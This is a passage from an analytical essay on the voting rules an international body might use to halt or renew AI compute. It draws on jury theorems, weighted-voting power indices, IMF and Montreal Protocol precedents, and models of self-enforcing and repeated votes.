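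If a mistaken halt and a missed halt are equally harmful, a body that decides by simple majority is worse than no body at all. It makes the wrong decision 9.9% of the time, whereas never halting would be wrong only 5% of the time. The seven-vote rule lowers the error rate to 3.1%.

No fixed fraction, such as two-thirds, is right for bodies of every size. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) makes the best supermajority depend on the group's size, its members' ability and its bias towards the status quo. The formula adds a number of votes to half the membership, and that number does not grow with the size of the group. If a mistaken halt and a mistaken failure to halt would be equally harmful, and the probability of danger is 5%, the formula adds about 1.7 votes. A halt then needs seven votes out of nine (78%), ten out of 15 (67%) or 53 out of 101 (52%).

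### How good the members are, and at what

When members are less accurate, each vote is weaker evidence, so the threshold should be further from one half. At 60% accuracy, the nine-member body should need nine votes to halt if the costs are equal, but only three if a missed halt costs 100 times as much. At 90% accuracy, it should need six and five votes respectively. Nitzan and Paroush also show that it can be best to ignore the members' votes. If each member were right only 55% of the time and the costs were equal, even a unanimous vote to halt would raise the probability of danger from 5% to only 24%, so no vote could justify a halt.

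If members differ in ability, the best rule gives each a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right. A member who is right 90% of the time then counts for 2.6 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time. In a group of three with one member at 90% and two at 70%, the best member should decide alone, provided the rule isn't adjusted for the harm from each kind of error or the prior probability that a halt is needed.

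The formula above assumes that members are as good at recognizing danger as at recognizing safety. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extends the result to a more general framework without this assumption. Suppose nine nervous members recognize a real danger 90% of the time but a harmless situation only 50% of the time. Their accuracy still averages 70%, but a vote to halt is now weaker evidence of danger, and a vote against is stronger evidence of safety. The four-vote threshold therefore rises to six and the seven-vote threshold to eight. If the members are complacent instead, recognizing danger 50% of the time and safety 90%, the thresholds fall to two and four. A designer who knew only that members were 70% accurate on average could not tell whether a halt should need two votes or six.

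### Members who read the same reports

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A secret ballot keeps members from copying one another's votes, but they may still make the same mistake for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room as common causes that push votes in the same direction. Members of a compute body would probably rely on the same few laboratories and safety institutes. If only the institute in a developer's own country could run the most sensitive tests, as one of the treaty proposals allows, every vote might depend on a single result.

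Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a group with shared evidence grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%.

Suppose the members' shared evidence is misleading one time in ten, and each member reads it correctly 75% of the time. Each member is then right 70% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. A majority of nine is right 86% of the time, compared with 90% if the members erred independently, and a majority of fifteen is right 89% of the time, compared with 95%. Adding more members cannot raise the figure above 90%.

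This also limits how far a vote can shift the odds of danger. Even a thousand unanimous members would establish only what the evidence suggests, which multiplies or divides those odds by at most nine. A unanimous vote to halt could raise a 5% chance of danger to at most 32%, so if a missed halt and a false one were equally harmful, no vote would justify a halt. If a missed halt were 200 times as harmful as a false one, no vote to continue would justify running the chips. Adding members would not help in either case, but a second source of evidence might. If two independent sources of this quality both pointed to danger, they could raise the chance from 5% to as much as 81%.

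The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why Condorcet's theorem still doesn't apply if votes are treated as independent once the shared evidence is fixed. The theorem also assumes that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and this is false of most members when the shared evidence is misleading.

Pressure can also make all the members err together. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* studies a court in which someone may have bribed or threatened all the judges into convicting. The case comes from the Talmud, where the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, must acquit a defendant if every judge wants to convict. The rule makes sense if a captured court always convicts unanimously, because a single dissent then shows that the judges were free to disagree.

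Even a very small chance of capture can matter. In a body of nine members who are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than an eight-to-one vote under Dewan's formula once the chance of capture exceeds about 1 in 11,000. If that chance is 1%, an eight-to-one vote for a halt would raise the probability of danger from 5% to 95%, but a unanimous vote would raise it only to 21%.

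It is hard to imagine a treaty under which the ninth vote cancels a halt. Whoever controlled the members could also order one of them to dissent, though Dewan argues that this kind of manipulation costs more. The reasoning is still relevant to renewals, because a powerful state or company could press members to keep the chips running. A unanimous renewal might then be less reassuring than one with a dissenter.

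### Members who think about how the others will vote

The analysis so far assumes that each member votes according to their own evidence. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that rational members might not do this, even if they all want the correct outcome. A member's vote changes the result only when the other votes for a halt are exactly one short of the number needed. A rational member will therefore consider what evidence the others must have seen to vote that way.

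Suppose a halt needs all nine votes, danger is as likely as not, and halting needlessly is as bad as failing to halt when there is danger. The vote of a member with reassuring evidence matters only if the other eight all vote to halt. If those eight are voting on their evidence, the odds of danger are then 377 to 1, even after counting the reassuring evidence, so the member votes to halt. But the others can reason the same way, and the more often they vote to halt regardless of their evidence, the less information their votes provide about the danger.

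The process settles at an equilibrium, in which no member can do better by changing only their own voting strategy. In this example, members with reassuring evidence vote to halt 77% of the time. Under the unanimity rule, false halts then occur 20% of the time and missed halts 48%, compared with 9.9% for each under a simple majority. If members voted on their evidence, unanimity would produce false halts only 0.002% of the time. Adding members raises the rate of false halts, from 14% with three members to 20% with nine and 21% with fifteen.

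In a renewal system, the same reasoning leads to missed halts. Buterin's scheme requires three bodies to all sign each week, which is meant to make missed halts almost impossible. But a body with alarming evidence knows that its refusal matters only if the other two are willing to sign, which suggests that they saw nothing wrong. If each body sometimes signs for that reason, missed halts rise from 2.7% to 14%, assuming the same accuracy, prior and costs as before.

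Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that Feddersen and Pesendorfer had left out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree usually produces a mistrial, after which the defendant may be tried again. Coughlan showed that with either feature, jurors can vote honestly in equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule. Mistrials help because a single vote then matters both when all the others want to convict and when all the others want to acquit, so jurors can no longer infer guilt just from assuming that their vote is decisive.

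A compute body has no obvious equivalent of a mistrial, since the chips either run or stop while the members argue. The closest option would be to extend the existing authorization briefly and vote again.

Discussion is easier to arrange, but it works only if members are honest. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) summarizes Coughlan's result that members reveal their information truthfully in a straw poll if and only if their preferences are close enough. A government whose economy depends on AI may want stronger proof of danger than one with few data centres, and so could gain by withholding an alarming test result. In one laboratory test, people shared information less fully than Coughlan's model predicts.

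The exact threshold may not matter if members can talk before they vote. Gerardi and Yariv allow any kind of discussion before the vote and find that every threshold except one vote and unanimity has the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. In a nine-member body, this covers every rule from two votes to eight. The outcomes are the same because members can settle the matter in discussion and then all vote the same way, so no single vote can change the result and nobody has a reason to deviate. Under unanimity, one member can still overturn what the group agreed, so fewer outcomes are possible.

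The choice between four votes and seven still matters. The theorem concerns the outcomes a group could reach, and different rules may lead it to different ones. *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out that the proof depends on everyone voting the same way after the discussion. Governments with opposed interests may well split, and the result then depends on the threshold.

In a later analysis, *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen found that unanimity can support a fully honest debate only if all members have identical preferences and everyone knows it. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Coughlan's defence of unanimity therefore applies poorly to a body of rival states, whose preferences are neither identical nor well known to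 one another.

### When one refusal stops everything

If any one member can halt the chips, the scheme faces a problem described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. Although all twenty may have meant well and judged carefully, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more countries there are, the further that estimate is likely to be from the truth.

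They show that the same problem arises in reverse when each member can block something that needs everyone's cooperation. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome. Their examples include the veto in the UN Security Council and treaties that every signatory must ratify. A weekly renewal that needs every signature has the same problem.

In their model, each member estimates the value of an action with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the true value of running the chips for another week is +1, so the right decision is to continue. Each member then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one refuses to continue is about 50% with four members, 79% with nine and 93% with fifteen.

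Repeated votes increase the risk of a false halt. Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies wrongly refused to sign one week in a hundred on average, and their mistakes were independent. If one refusal were enough to cause a halt, the chance of at least one false halt within a year would be 79%. If a halt required two refusals in the same week, the chance would be between 1% and 2%.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. Members could pool their information first, although this is sometimes impractical or dangerous, as when the information would help someone build a weapon. Members could also correct for the curse on their own, by asking how valuable the action would be if theirs were the most extreme estimate. In one version of the model, someone able to act alone should go ahead only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 when there are two such people, and 1 when there are four. A member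 with the power to block would set a similar bar for refusing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer attribute the same reasoning to jurors. This correction reduces the harm done by a one-refusal rule but doesn't remove it. In the three-body example above, it lowers false halts from 66% to 50% but raises missed halts to 14%, whereas a two-of-three rule produces 22% of each.

A majority vote is the remedy that best suits an international body. In the paper's simulations, it comes close to the best possible result because it follows the middle estimate and ignores outliers. Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most extreme member helps. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though not that person's own mistakes.

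There is a case for leaving some power with lone dissenters. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks have brought about much progress, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues would presumably have objected. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because people were otherwise too deferential. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more strongly.

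If the prior probability that a halt is needed is 5%, letting any one of nine members halt AI compute is the best rule only if a missed halt is at least 7,200 times as bad as a false one. Someone who thinks a missed halt could mean human extinction may accept that ratio. But the formula leaves out how governments would react to a system that stopped the world's AI chips for no reason in about 91% of votes. They would probably dismantle it or find a way around it, leaving it useless against a real danger.

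### Values the members would have to agree on

Nitzan and Paroush treat the prior and the costs as facts about the person making the decision, but an international body has no such person. The next table shows how much the number of votes needed depends on those inputs, again for nine members who are each right 70% of the time.

| Prior probability of danger | Equal costs | Missed halt costs 10 times as much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
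|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 votes | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 1% | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 5% | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The table includes every threshold from one vote to nine. At a cost ratio of 100, a government that thought the danger was 0.1% likely would want six votes, and one that thought it was 50% likely would want two, even if they agreed on everything else. Moderate disagreements matter less, because either the cost ratio or the odds of danger must change by a factor of about 5.4 to move the threshold by one vote.

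Governments would also disagree about how bad a false halt or a missed halt would be, and more evidence could not settle that disagreement. A false halt would hurt a country with many data centres far more than one with few, and a missed halt might look worse to a country that expected little benefit from AI. These countries would therefore prefer different thresholds. They might also vote according to their interests, in which case p would no longer measure how well they judge the danger.

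F and M both depend on how long a decision lasts. If members vote every week, they can correct a false halt at the next vote, so F might be only a week of lost computing. M might also be small if a halt could safely wait a week. If it could not, M would stay the same while F fell, so the threshold should fall. Lifting a halt is a separate decision and needs new values of π, F and M in the formula.

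The members' accuracy would be just as hard to establish. A court can sometimes learn from later evidence that it convicted an innocent person. But if a body halted AI compute and nothing went wrong, its members could not easily tell whether the halt had prevented a disaster or been unnecessary. If they failed to halt when they should have, the mistake might be obvious afterwards, but possibly too late to adjust the voting rule.

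## Weighted votes, vetoes and the power to block

Governments with large AI industries would lose the most compute in a halt, and many of them would want more than one vote each. But a member's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the example of Luxembourg in the council of what later became the European Union. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Passing a proposal took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote, 6% of the total, could change the result only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes for a proposal, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

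### Measuring power

The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. A member is critical to a group if the group has enough votes to pass a motion with that member but not without it. A member's index is the number of groups to which it is critical, out of every possible group of members, divided by the total of these numbers for all members.

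The sociologist James Coleman proposed two other measures in 1971. Suppose a body has n members, so that there are 2^n possible groups. W of these groups have enough votes to pass a motion, and a given member is critical to s of them. Then

power to prevent action = s / W

power to initiate action = s / (2^n − W).

A member's power to prevent action is the share of winning groups that would lose if the member left. A member's power to initiate action is the share of losing groups that would win if the member joined. A member with a veto has 100% power to prevent action, because no group can win without that member.

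Coleman's measures are more useful than the Banzhaf index for a body that controls chips. If members vote on renewing authorization, a member's power to prevent action is its power to halt the chips, and its power to initiate action is its power to keep them running. If they vote on a motion to halt, these are reversed. The Banzhaf index is the same for both kinds of motion, so it does not distinguish a member's power to halt the chips from its power to keep them running.

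### Five members and three thresholds

Suppose five members, A to E, have 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 votes. A motion passes if it gets at least 51, 67 or 85 of the 100 votes, depending on the rule. Writers on voting power call this threshold the quota. A member can block a motion alone if the other four together have too few votes to pass it.

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Motion to renew: who can halt the chips alone | Motion to halt: who can keep the chips running alone |
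|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 67 | 34 | A | A |
| 85 | 16 | A or B | A or B |

C has 15 votes, one fewer than it needs for a veto at the highest threshold. The next table gives the three measures of power.

| Votes needed to pass | Member | Banzhaf index | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A | 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 51 | B and C, each | 17% | 29% | 22% |
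| 51 | D and E, each | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| 67 | A | 40% | 100% | 33% |
| 67 | B | 30% | 75% | 25% |
| 67 | C, D and E, each | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| 85 | A and B, each | 29% | 100% | 14% |
| 85 | C, D and E, each | 14% | 50% | 7% |

B has ten more votes than C but no more power when the threshold is 51 votes. Raising the threshold to 85 gives B as much power as A, which has 15 more votes. The same change lowers A's Banzhaf index from 50% to 29% but raises its power to prevent action from 86% to 100%. A government in A's position that wanted to be able to block decisions would prefer the higher threshold, despite its lower index.

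Raising the threshold also makes it harder for the body to act. Of the 32 possible groups, 14 can pass a motion if the threshold is 51 votes, eight if it is 67, and four if it is 85.

All these figures treat every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. Governments vote with their allies, so the figures describe the rules and do not predict results. For instance, if D and E always voted with A, the three would have 60 votes and decide everything at the lowest threshold.

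### What the votes could be based on

Equal votes are the simplest choice and would give the United States and China about 0.5% of the votes each in a body of 193 states. Votes in proportion to population would favour India and China. A compromise is to make a country's voting power proportional to the square root of its population, as the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. If N people vote at random in a national election, the chance that one person's vote decides it is roughly √(2/(πN)). This chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so Penrose argued that giving each government power in proportion to √N would make all citizens equally influential. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would get about twice the power.

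Penrose's rule is about power, so allocating votes by square roots is only right if members' power is roughly proportional to their votes. This depends on the voting threshold. For the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Petróczy found that power and votes match best at a threshold of 58 to 60%.

Bodies that spend money often weight votes by members' contributions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, gives the example of ITER, the international nuclear fusion project, where the European Union has 45% of the votes and no other member has more than about 10%. However, ITER requires unanimity for many important decisions, and the weights make no difference to those.

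Votes could also be weighted by each country's share of AI compute. The nearest precedent in Forethought's review is Intelsat, the satellite organization, where votes depended on how much each member used the system. Under its early rules, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could meet without European support, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not veto it.

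Compute is far more concentrated than population or money. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including chips that China makes itself. The table shows the effects of different weights, using rough population figures for the square-root rule.

| Basis for votes | United States | China | Who could block alone at two-thirds | Who could block alone at 85% |
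|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, 193 states | 0.5% | 0.5% | Nobody | Nobody |
| Square root of population | About 2% | About 4.5% | Nobody | Nobody |
| Money, as in the IMF | 16.5% | 6.1% | Nobody | United States |
| AI compute added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | United States | United States |

With 72% of the votes, the United States could also pass any motion by itself under a simple majority or two-thirds rule, and no other country's votes, including China's, could change the result. At an 85% threshold, the United States would need partners, but China alone would not be enough because the two would have only 82%. If all the other countries voted their 18% as a bloc, the United States would need that bloc to pass a motion, and China, like Luxembourg, would have votes that could never change the result. China could block a motion alone only if the threshold were at least 91%.

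The trend favours the United States, which accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. But shares can change quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that China's share of global AI supercomputer performance rose from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% at the start of 2022, then fell to about 15% by March 2025. The 2022 peak may reflect gaps in the data.

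Members would also have to agree on what to count. China has about 18% of AI chips by number, according to 何, but a smaller share of computing power because its chips are weaker. If votes depended on who owned the chips rather than where they were, Chinese companies would have had just over 5% of the votes at the end of 2025, based on estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Those estimates leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks make up roughly a third of China's compute, though its estimate of their number ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.6 million. China might have to reveal those chips to get votes for them.

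Weighting votes by compute could help a body that halts compute find out where the chips are, which it needs to know. But it also rewards countries for building more data centres, an odd incentive in a treaty meant to restrain AI, and it gives the most control to the country that would lose the most from a halt.

### The IMF's 85% rule

A high threshold can turn a modest share of the votes into a veto, as it does at the IMF. Members' votes there depend mainly on their financial stakes, which roughly reflect the size of their economies. Most decisions of the Board of Governors need a simple majority of the votes, but an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty needs the support of three-fifths of the members, with 85% of the voting power. The United States has 16.49%, so the other 190 members, with 83.51% between them, cannot amend the treaty without American consent even if they all agree.

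The United States is the only country that can block a decision alone, but other countries can do so together, such as Japan, China and Germany, which hold 17.5% of the votes between them. Under the same rule, either the United States or those three together could halt the world's AI chips if the vote were on renewing chip authorizations, or keep them running if the vote were on a motion to halt.

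Petróczy's figures for the IMF show again how the Banzhaf index can mislead. The index for the United States is 23.26% under a simple majority, well above its share of the votes. Under an 85% majority it is 2.91%, the same to two decimal places as for Japan, China and Germany. Almost every large member is critical to almost every winning group at that threshold, so their index values are nearly equal and don't show the American veto.

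The United States used this power to hold up a reform for years. In December 2010 the governors agreed to expand the IMF's funds and give countries such as China, Brazil and Mexico more say. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) called American approval "essential" and said the country had still not given it. Congress approved the package more than five years after the governors did, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. The American administration had supported the reform, so in practice Congress held the veto. A body that had to renew authorizations every week could not wait for parliaments, so its members would need standing permission from their legislatures to vote.

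A country with a veto of this kind can also use it to block the veto's removal. *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* calculates that redistributing all votes by the IMF's current formula would cut the American share to 13.99% and end the veto. But redistribution also needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block it. The paper counts a reform as politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and rivals such as China do not gain one. Under a proposal published by the World Economic Forum, if the American share ever fell below 15%, the governors would promise not to consider any decision needing 85% without American consent. In a compute body, a weighting that suited the countries leading in 2026 could therefore be very hard to change after others had caught up.

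### Separate majorities for two groups

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, gives the power to block to groups of countries instead of single ones. When members want to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, they first seek consensus and can vote only as a last resort. The change needs two-thirds of the countries present and voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of industrialized ones. It then binds every member, even those that voted against it.

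The original rule was closer to compute weighting. It required two-thirds of the members, together accounting for at least half of the total consumption of the chemicals, so the countries that used the most had the most say over cuts. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this rule with the separate majorities.

Under this rule, far fewer countries can block a proposal if they come from the same group. The treaty has 198 parties, of which roughly 50 count as industrialized. If every party voted, about 26 industrialized countries could defeat a proposal, whereas blocking it under the two-thirds rule alone would take 67 countries.

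A compute body could have one group of countries with large AI industries and another for everyone else. The size of the first group would determine how easily its members could block a decision. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority of the group would require both of them, so each would in effect have a veto. With seven members, it would take four to block a decision.

Requiring a majority in each group of countries may not satisfy a powerful country, either. The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, can require a decision to have the support of two-thirds of its members and a majority in each of several groups. Forethought tentatively concludes that the authority lost the United States as a member because it would not adopt weighted voting.

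### Why a major state would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over new rules for AI chips. The other states could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state, perhaps because of an unrelated political quarrel or to force that state to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie see no reliable way to guarantee that rules will be neutral. A state that foresaw this would negotiate, before joining, for enough votes to protect itself.

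Under a k-of-n rule, the state would need n − k + 1 votes to be sure of blocking a decision, not the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. If 10 of 15 votes are needed, a state with five can still be outvoted ten to five.

Aarne and Petrie also give a reason states might accept a supermajority rule without a veto. Outvoting a single state can be useful, for example to stop it from gathering too much power through AI. States might agree to this if they were "sufficiently uncertain whether they would be that individual state". A government that did not know whether it would be ahead or behind in ten years might want a rule that could restrain the leader.

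This argument works better for some countries than for others. Britain, India or Japan could plausibly end up on either side of such a vote. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it could be fairly sure that a rule against the leader would target it, at least for the next few years. China has reason to expect American allies to vote against it. Uncertainty about the future therefore probably would not persuade either the United States or China to give up a veto, and their participation matters most.

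The case for a veto also depends on what members can vote on. A state has less reason to fear being outvoted if a halt must apply to everyone, as in Buterin's scheme, but countries that had fallen behind might still vote for a halt just to stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

A state that wants protection from its rivals needs only the power to block new restrictions or a motion to halt, not the power to block renewals, which would let it shut down everyone else. A treaty could give major states a veto over rules that single out a country but let a majority or supermajority decide on a general halt. This would address much of Aarne and Petrie's concern, though members would argue about whether seemingly neutral rules were in fact neutral.

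### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

Another explanation for vetoes is that an outvoted country may refuse to comply. *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006) studies how sovereign countries should vote if no outside power can make them obey. In its basic model, countries vote repeatedly on actions that work only if everyone takes part. A halt to AI training is a fair example, since one country that kept training could undermine it.

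Each action brings every country a benefit B. It costs supporters a small amount c, which is less than B, and costs opponents a larger amount C, which is more than B. Nobody knows in advance which side they will be on in future votes. If an outside power could enforce decisions, the best rule for N countries would be to act whenever the number in favour is at least

N × (C − B) / (C − c).

Suppose there are 15 countries, B is 1, c is 0.4 and C is 1.8. The formula gives 8.6, so nine votes should be enough.

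Without enforcement, an outvoted country has to decide whether to comply. Complying costs it C − B, or 0.8 in this example. If it refuses, cooperation collapses and it loses the benefits of all future decisions. Maggi and Morelli show that it will comply only if

C − B ≤ U × δ/(1 − δ),

where U is the average gain per decision under the voting rule and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a country values the next decision compared with the current one. If each country is equally likely to be for or against an action, and they make up their minds independently, U is only about 0.034. The outvoted country will then comply only if it expects the equivalent of about 24 more decisions to follow.

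If the countries care too little about the future for the nine-vote rule to work, unanimity is the best rule in this model. Raising the threshold to 10 or 12 votes does not help. An outvoted country still gains 0.8 by refusing, and it loses less if cooperation ends, because the higher threshold blocks some worthwhile actions. Only unanimity removes the temptation to refuse, since nobody is ever outvoted. But in this example all 15 countries would agree only about once in 33,000 votes, so they would almost never act. Real governments agree more often because their interests overlap.

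Forethought's summary of a study of about 300 organizations fits this account. Security organizations and small organizations were more likely than others to require unanimity. Maggi and Morelli also find that under some conditions a group should use unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority rule for routine ones, as the European Union does. A global halt to AI compute would be a high-stakes decision.

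All countries are equal in their model, but they suspect that if some had less to lose from a breakdown, the best rule would often give only those countries a veto. Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, extended the model to unequal countries. The best rule he found is equivalent to weighted voting and in some cases resembles the UN Security Council's voting rule.

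Frequent votes make majority rule easier to sustain, because more future decisions are at stake. With weekly renewals, 24 decisions would take less than six months. But this helps only if governments expect the arrangement to matter for that long. A government that thought it could gain a permanent lead in AI within three months might not care about losing its partners' cooperation after that.

If chips stopped running without enough signatures, an outvoted country could not keep its own running by ignoring the decision. Maggi and Morelli's argument for unanimity would then no longer apply. The situation would be close to one in which an outside power enforces decisions, and for that case they find that some form of majority rule is almost always best.

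However, the chips could not make a country install them, stop it from tampering with them, or keep it from building unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie point out that a country able to make its own chips could gradually leave by producing chips without the controls, although this would take long enough for others to react. When they wrote in 2025, no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Governments would still have to switch off older chips that lack secure hardware, so the temptation in Maggi and Morelli's model would remain for those chips.

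Effective enforcement could also make majority rule harder to agree on. A country that joins an ordinary organization knows it can defy a decision it cannot accept, so it risks relatively little by agreeing to majority rule. If a vote to halt really did shut down the chips, the country would lose that option. More effective locks would therefore give a major state more reason to demand a veto before it let anyone install them.

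## Different thresholds for stopping and resuming, and authorization that expires

After a halt, members of the body controlling AI chips would have to vote every week or month on whether to restore them, often on much the same evidence as before. A treaty can set different thresholds for stopping and restoring compute, but the two must be compatible.

### When both motions can pass

Suppose a body has nine members, a motion to stop the chips needs a votes, and a motion to resume needs b. If h members favour a halt, the other 9 − h favour running. The motion to stop passes when h is at least a, and the motion to resume passes when 9 − h is at least b. The same opinions can pass both motions if

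a + b ≤ 9.

For example, with a = 4 and b = 5, four members can stop the chips, the other five can restart them, and the four can stop them again without anyone changing their mind.

If the thresholds for stopping and resuming add up to 10, the members' current opinions alone decide whether the chips run. If the sum is higher, neither motion can pass when opinion is split in certain ways, and the chips then stay on or off as they were.

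| Votes to stop | Votes to resume | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | Chips can flip back and forth if 3 or 4 members favour a halt |
| 4 | 6 | Chips are off if 4 or more favour a halt, and on otherwise |
| 5 | 5 | Chips are off if 5 or more favour a halt, and on otherwise |
| 4 | 8 | Current state persists if 2 or 3 favour a halt |
| 7 | 7 | Current state persists if 3 to 6 favour a halt |

Requiring seven of nine votes either to halt compute or to resume it strongly favors the status quo. Six members who wanted a halt could not get one, nor could six turn the chips back on once they were off.

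A rule that requires four of nine votes to stop and six to resume applies the same standard of evidence in both directions. In the earlier example, each of the nine members is right 70% of the time, the danger is 5% likely, and a missed halt is 100 times as harmful as a false one. Under those assumptions, four votes are enough to justify a halt and three are not, so the chips should run whenever six or more members want them to. Requiring eight votes to resume would need a separate justification, because the body would then treat the same evidence differently depending on whether the chips were on or off.

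Under periodic renewal, the thresholds for stopping and resuming always add up to one more than the number of members, so the current state has no advantage. Members answer the same question each week, whether or not the chips ran the week before. Making halts harder to end than to begin requires a separate rule for resuming, such as eight signatures out of nine after a halt instead of the usual six.

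### Reasons for a wider gap

Switching the chips off or on does some harm, such as lost work and interrupted services, which might justify requiring stronger evidence for either change, but the effect on the best thresholds is small. Suppose that each switch in the nine-member example does a fixed amount of harm, and that members consider only the coming week. If that harm is less than 58% of the harm from a week's needless halt, the best thresholds are still four votes to stop and six to resume. If it is between 58% and 92%, resuming should take seven votes, but stopping should still take four. A restart usually lasts longer than a week, so the harm from switching is spread over more time and affects the thresholds even less.

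Irreversible harm is a better reason, because if one week of running the wrong system could cause a disaster, a halt must survive every vote for as long as the danger lasts. The pause of one to two years that Buterin describes in *d/acc* would have to survive 52 to 104 weekly votes. The next table assumes that each of the nine members forms a fresh opinion every week, independently of the others, and is right 70% of the time.

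| Votes needed to resume, out of 9 | Chance of a restart within a year while the danger is real | Average wait for a restart once the danger has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 1.4 weeks |
| 7 | 20% | 2.2 weeks |
| 8 | 2.2% | 5.1 weeks |
| 9 | 0.1% | 25 weeks |
| 6, in two consecutive weeks | 3% | 3.2 weeks |

On these assumptions, a threshold of eight adds less than four weeks to a needless halt and makes a disastrous restart much less likely. But real governments do not form fresh opinions every week. If members never changed their minds, the six-vote rule would wrongly restart the chips only 2.5% of the time, however often they voted. The eight-vote rule would keep the chips off forever in 80% of cases, even after the danger had passed. The right gap between the thresholds for stopping and resuming therefore depends on how often governments change their minds.

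Requiring six votes in two consecutive weeks to restart does nearly as well as requiring eight votes once, and the chips come back sooner. It also takes four members to block a restart instead of two. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) analyse a rule of this kind for referendums in which one option is irreversible. In their model, voters choose repeatedly between leaving a union for good and remaining for now. Under a simple majority rule, they can end up leaving very quickly even when society would be better off never leaving. A voter who expects the others to choose to leave soon anyway has little reason to give up a short-term gain just to delay it.

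The same could happen during a halt. A government might think the chips should stay off but expect the others to restart them next month. It would gain little by holding out, so it might vote to restart now. If a restart needs two consecutive majorities, defeating it in one vote guarantees a longer delay, so the government has more reason to hold out. But the rule also delays justified restarts. Moldovanu and Rosar prefer to require a set margin for a final decision either way and to hold another vote if neither side reaches it. They also find that setting the threshold for the irreversible option too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

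### Voters who expect another chance

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study voters who can adopt a project now or wait and vote again later. Adoption is permanent in the basic model. Voters know whether the project would benefit them now, but not whether it would in the second period. In their main example, a simple majority would be the best rule if there could be only one vote. When voters can wait, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two-thirds, and a simple majority is worse than every other rule, including unanimity.

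The prospect of a second vote distorts the first. Voters who would lose from a good project today reject it because it may pass later, when they might benefit, and voters who would gain from a bad project today accept it because they expect the others to adopt it later anyway. A higher threshold weakens both motives by making later adoption less likely.

If the project is a restart that could do permanent harm, Messner and Polborn's result supports a threshold of six votes out of nine. The example of 70% accurate members also gave six votes, but this is a coincidence, because those members are uncertain about a danger they all share, while Messner and Polborn's voters are uncertain about their own future interests.

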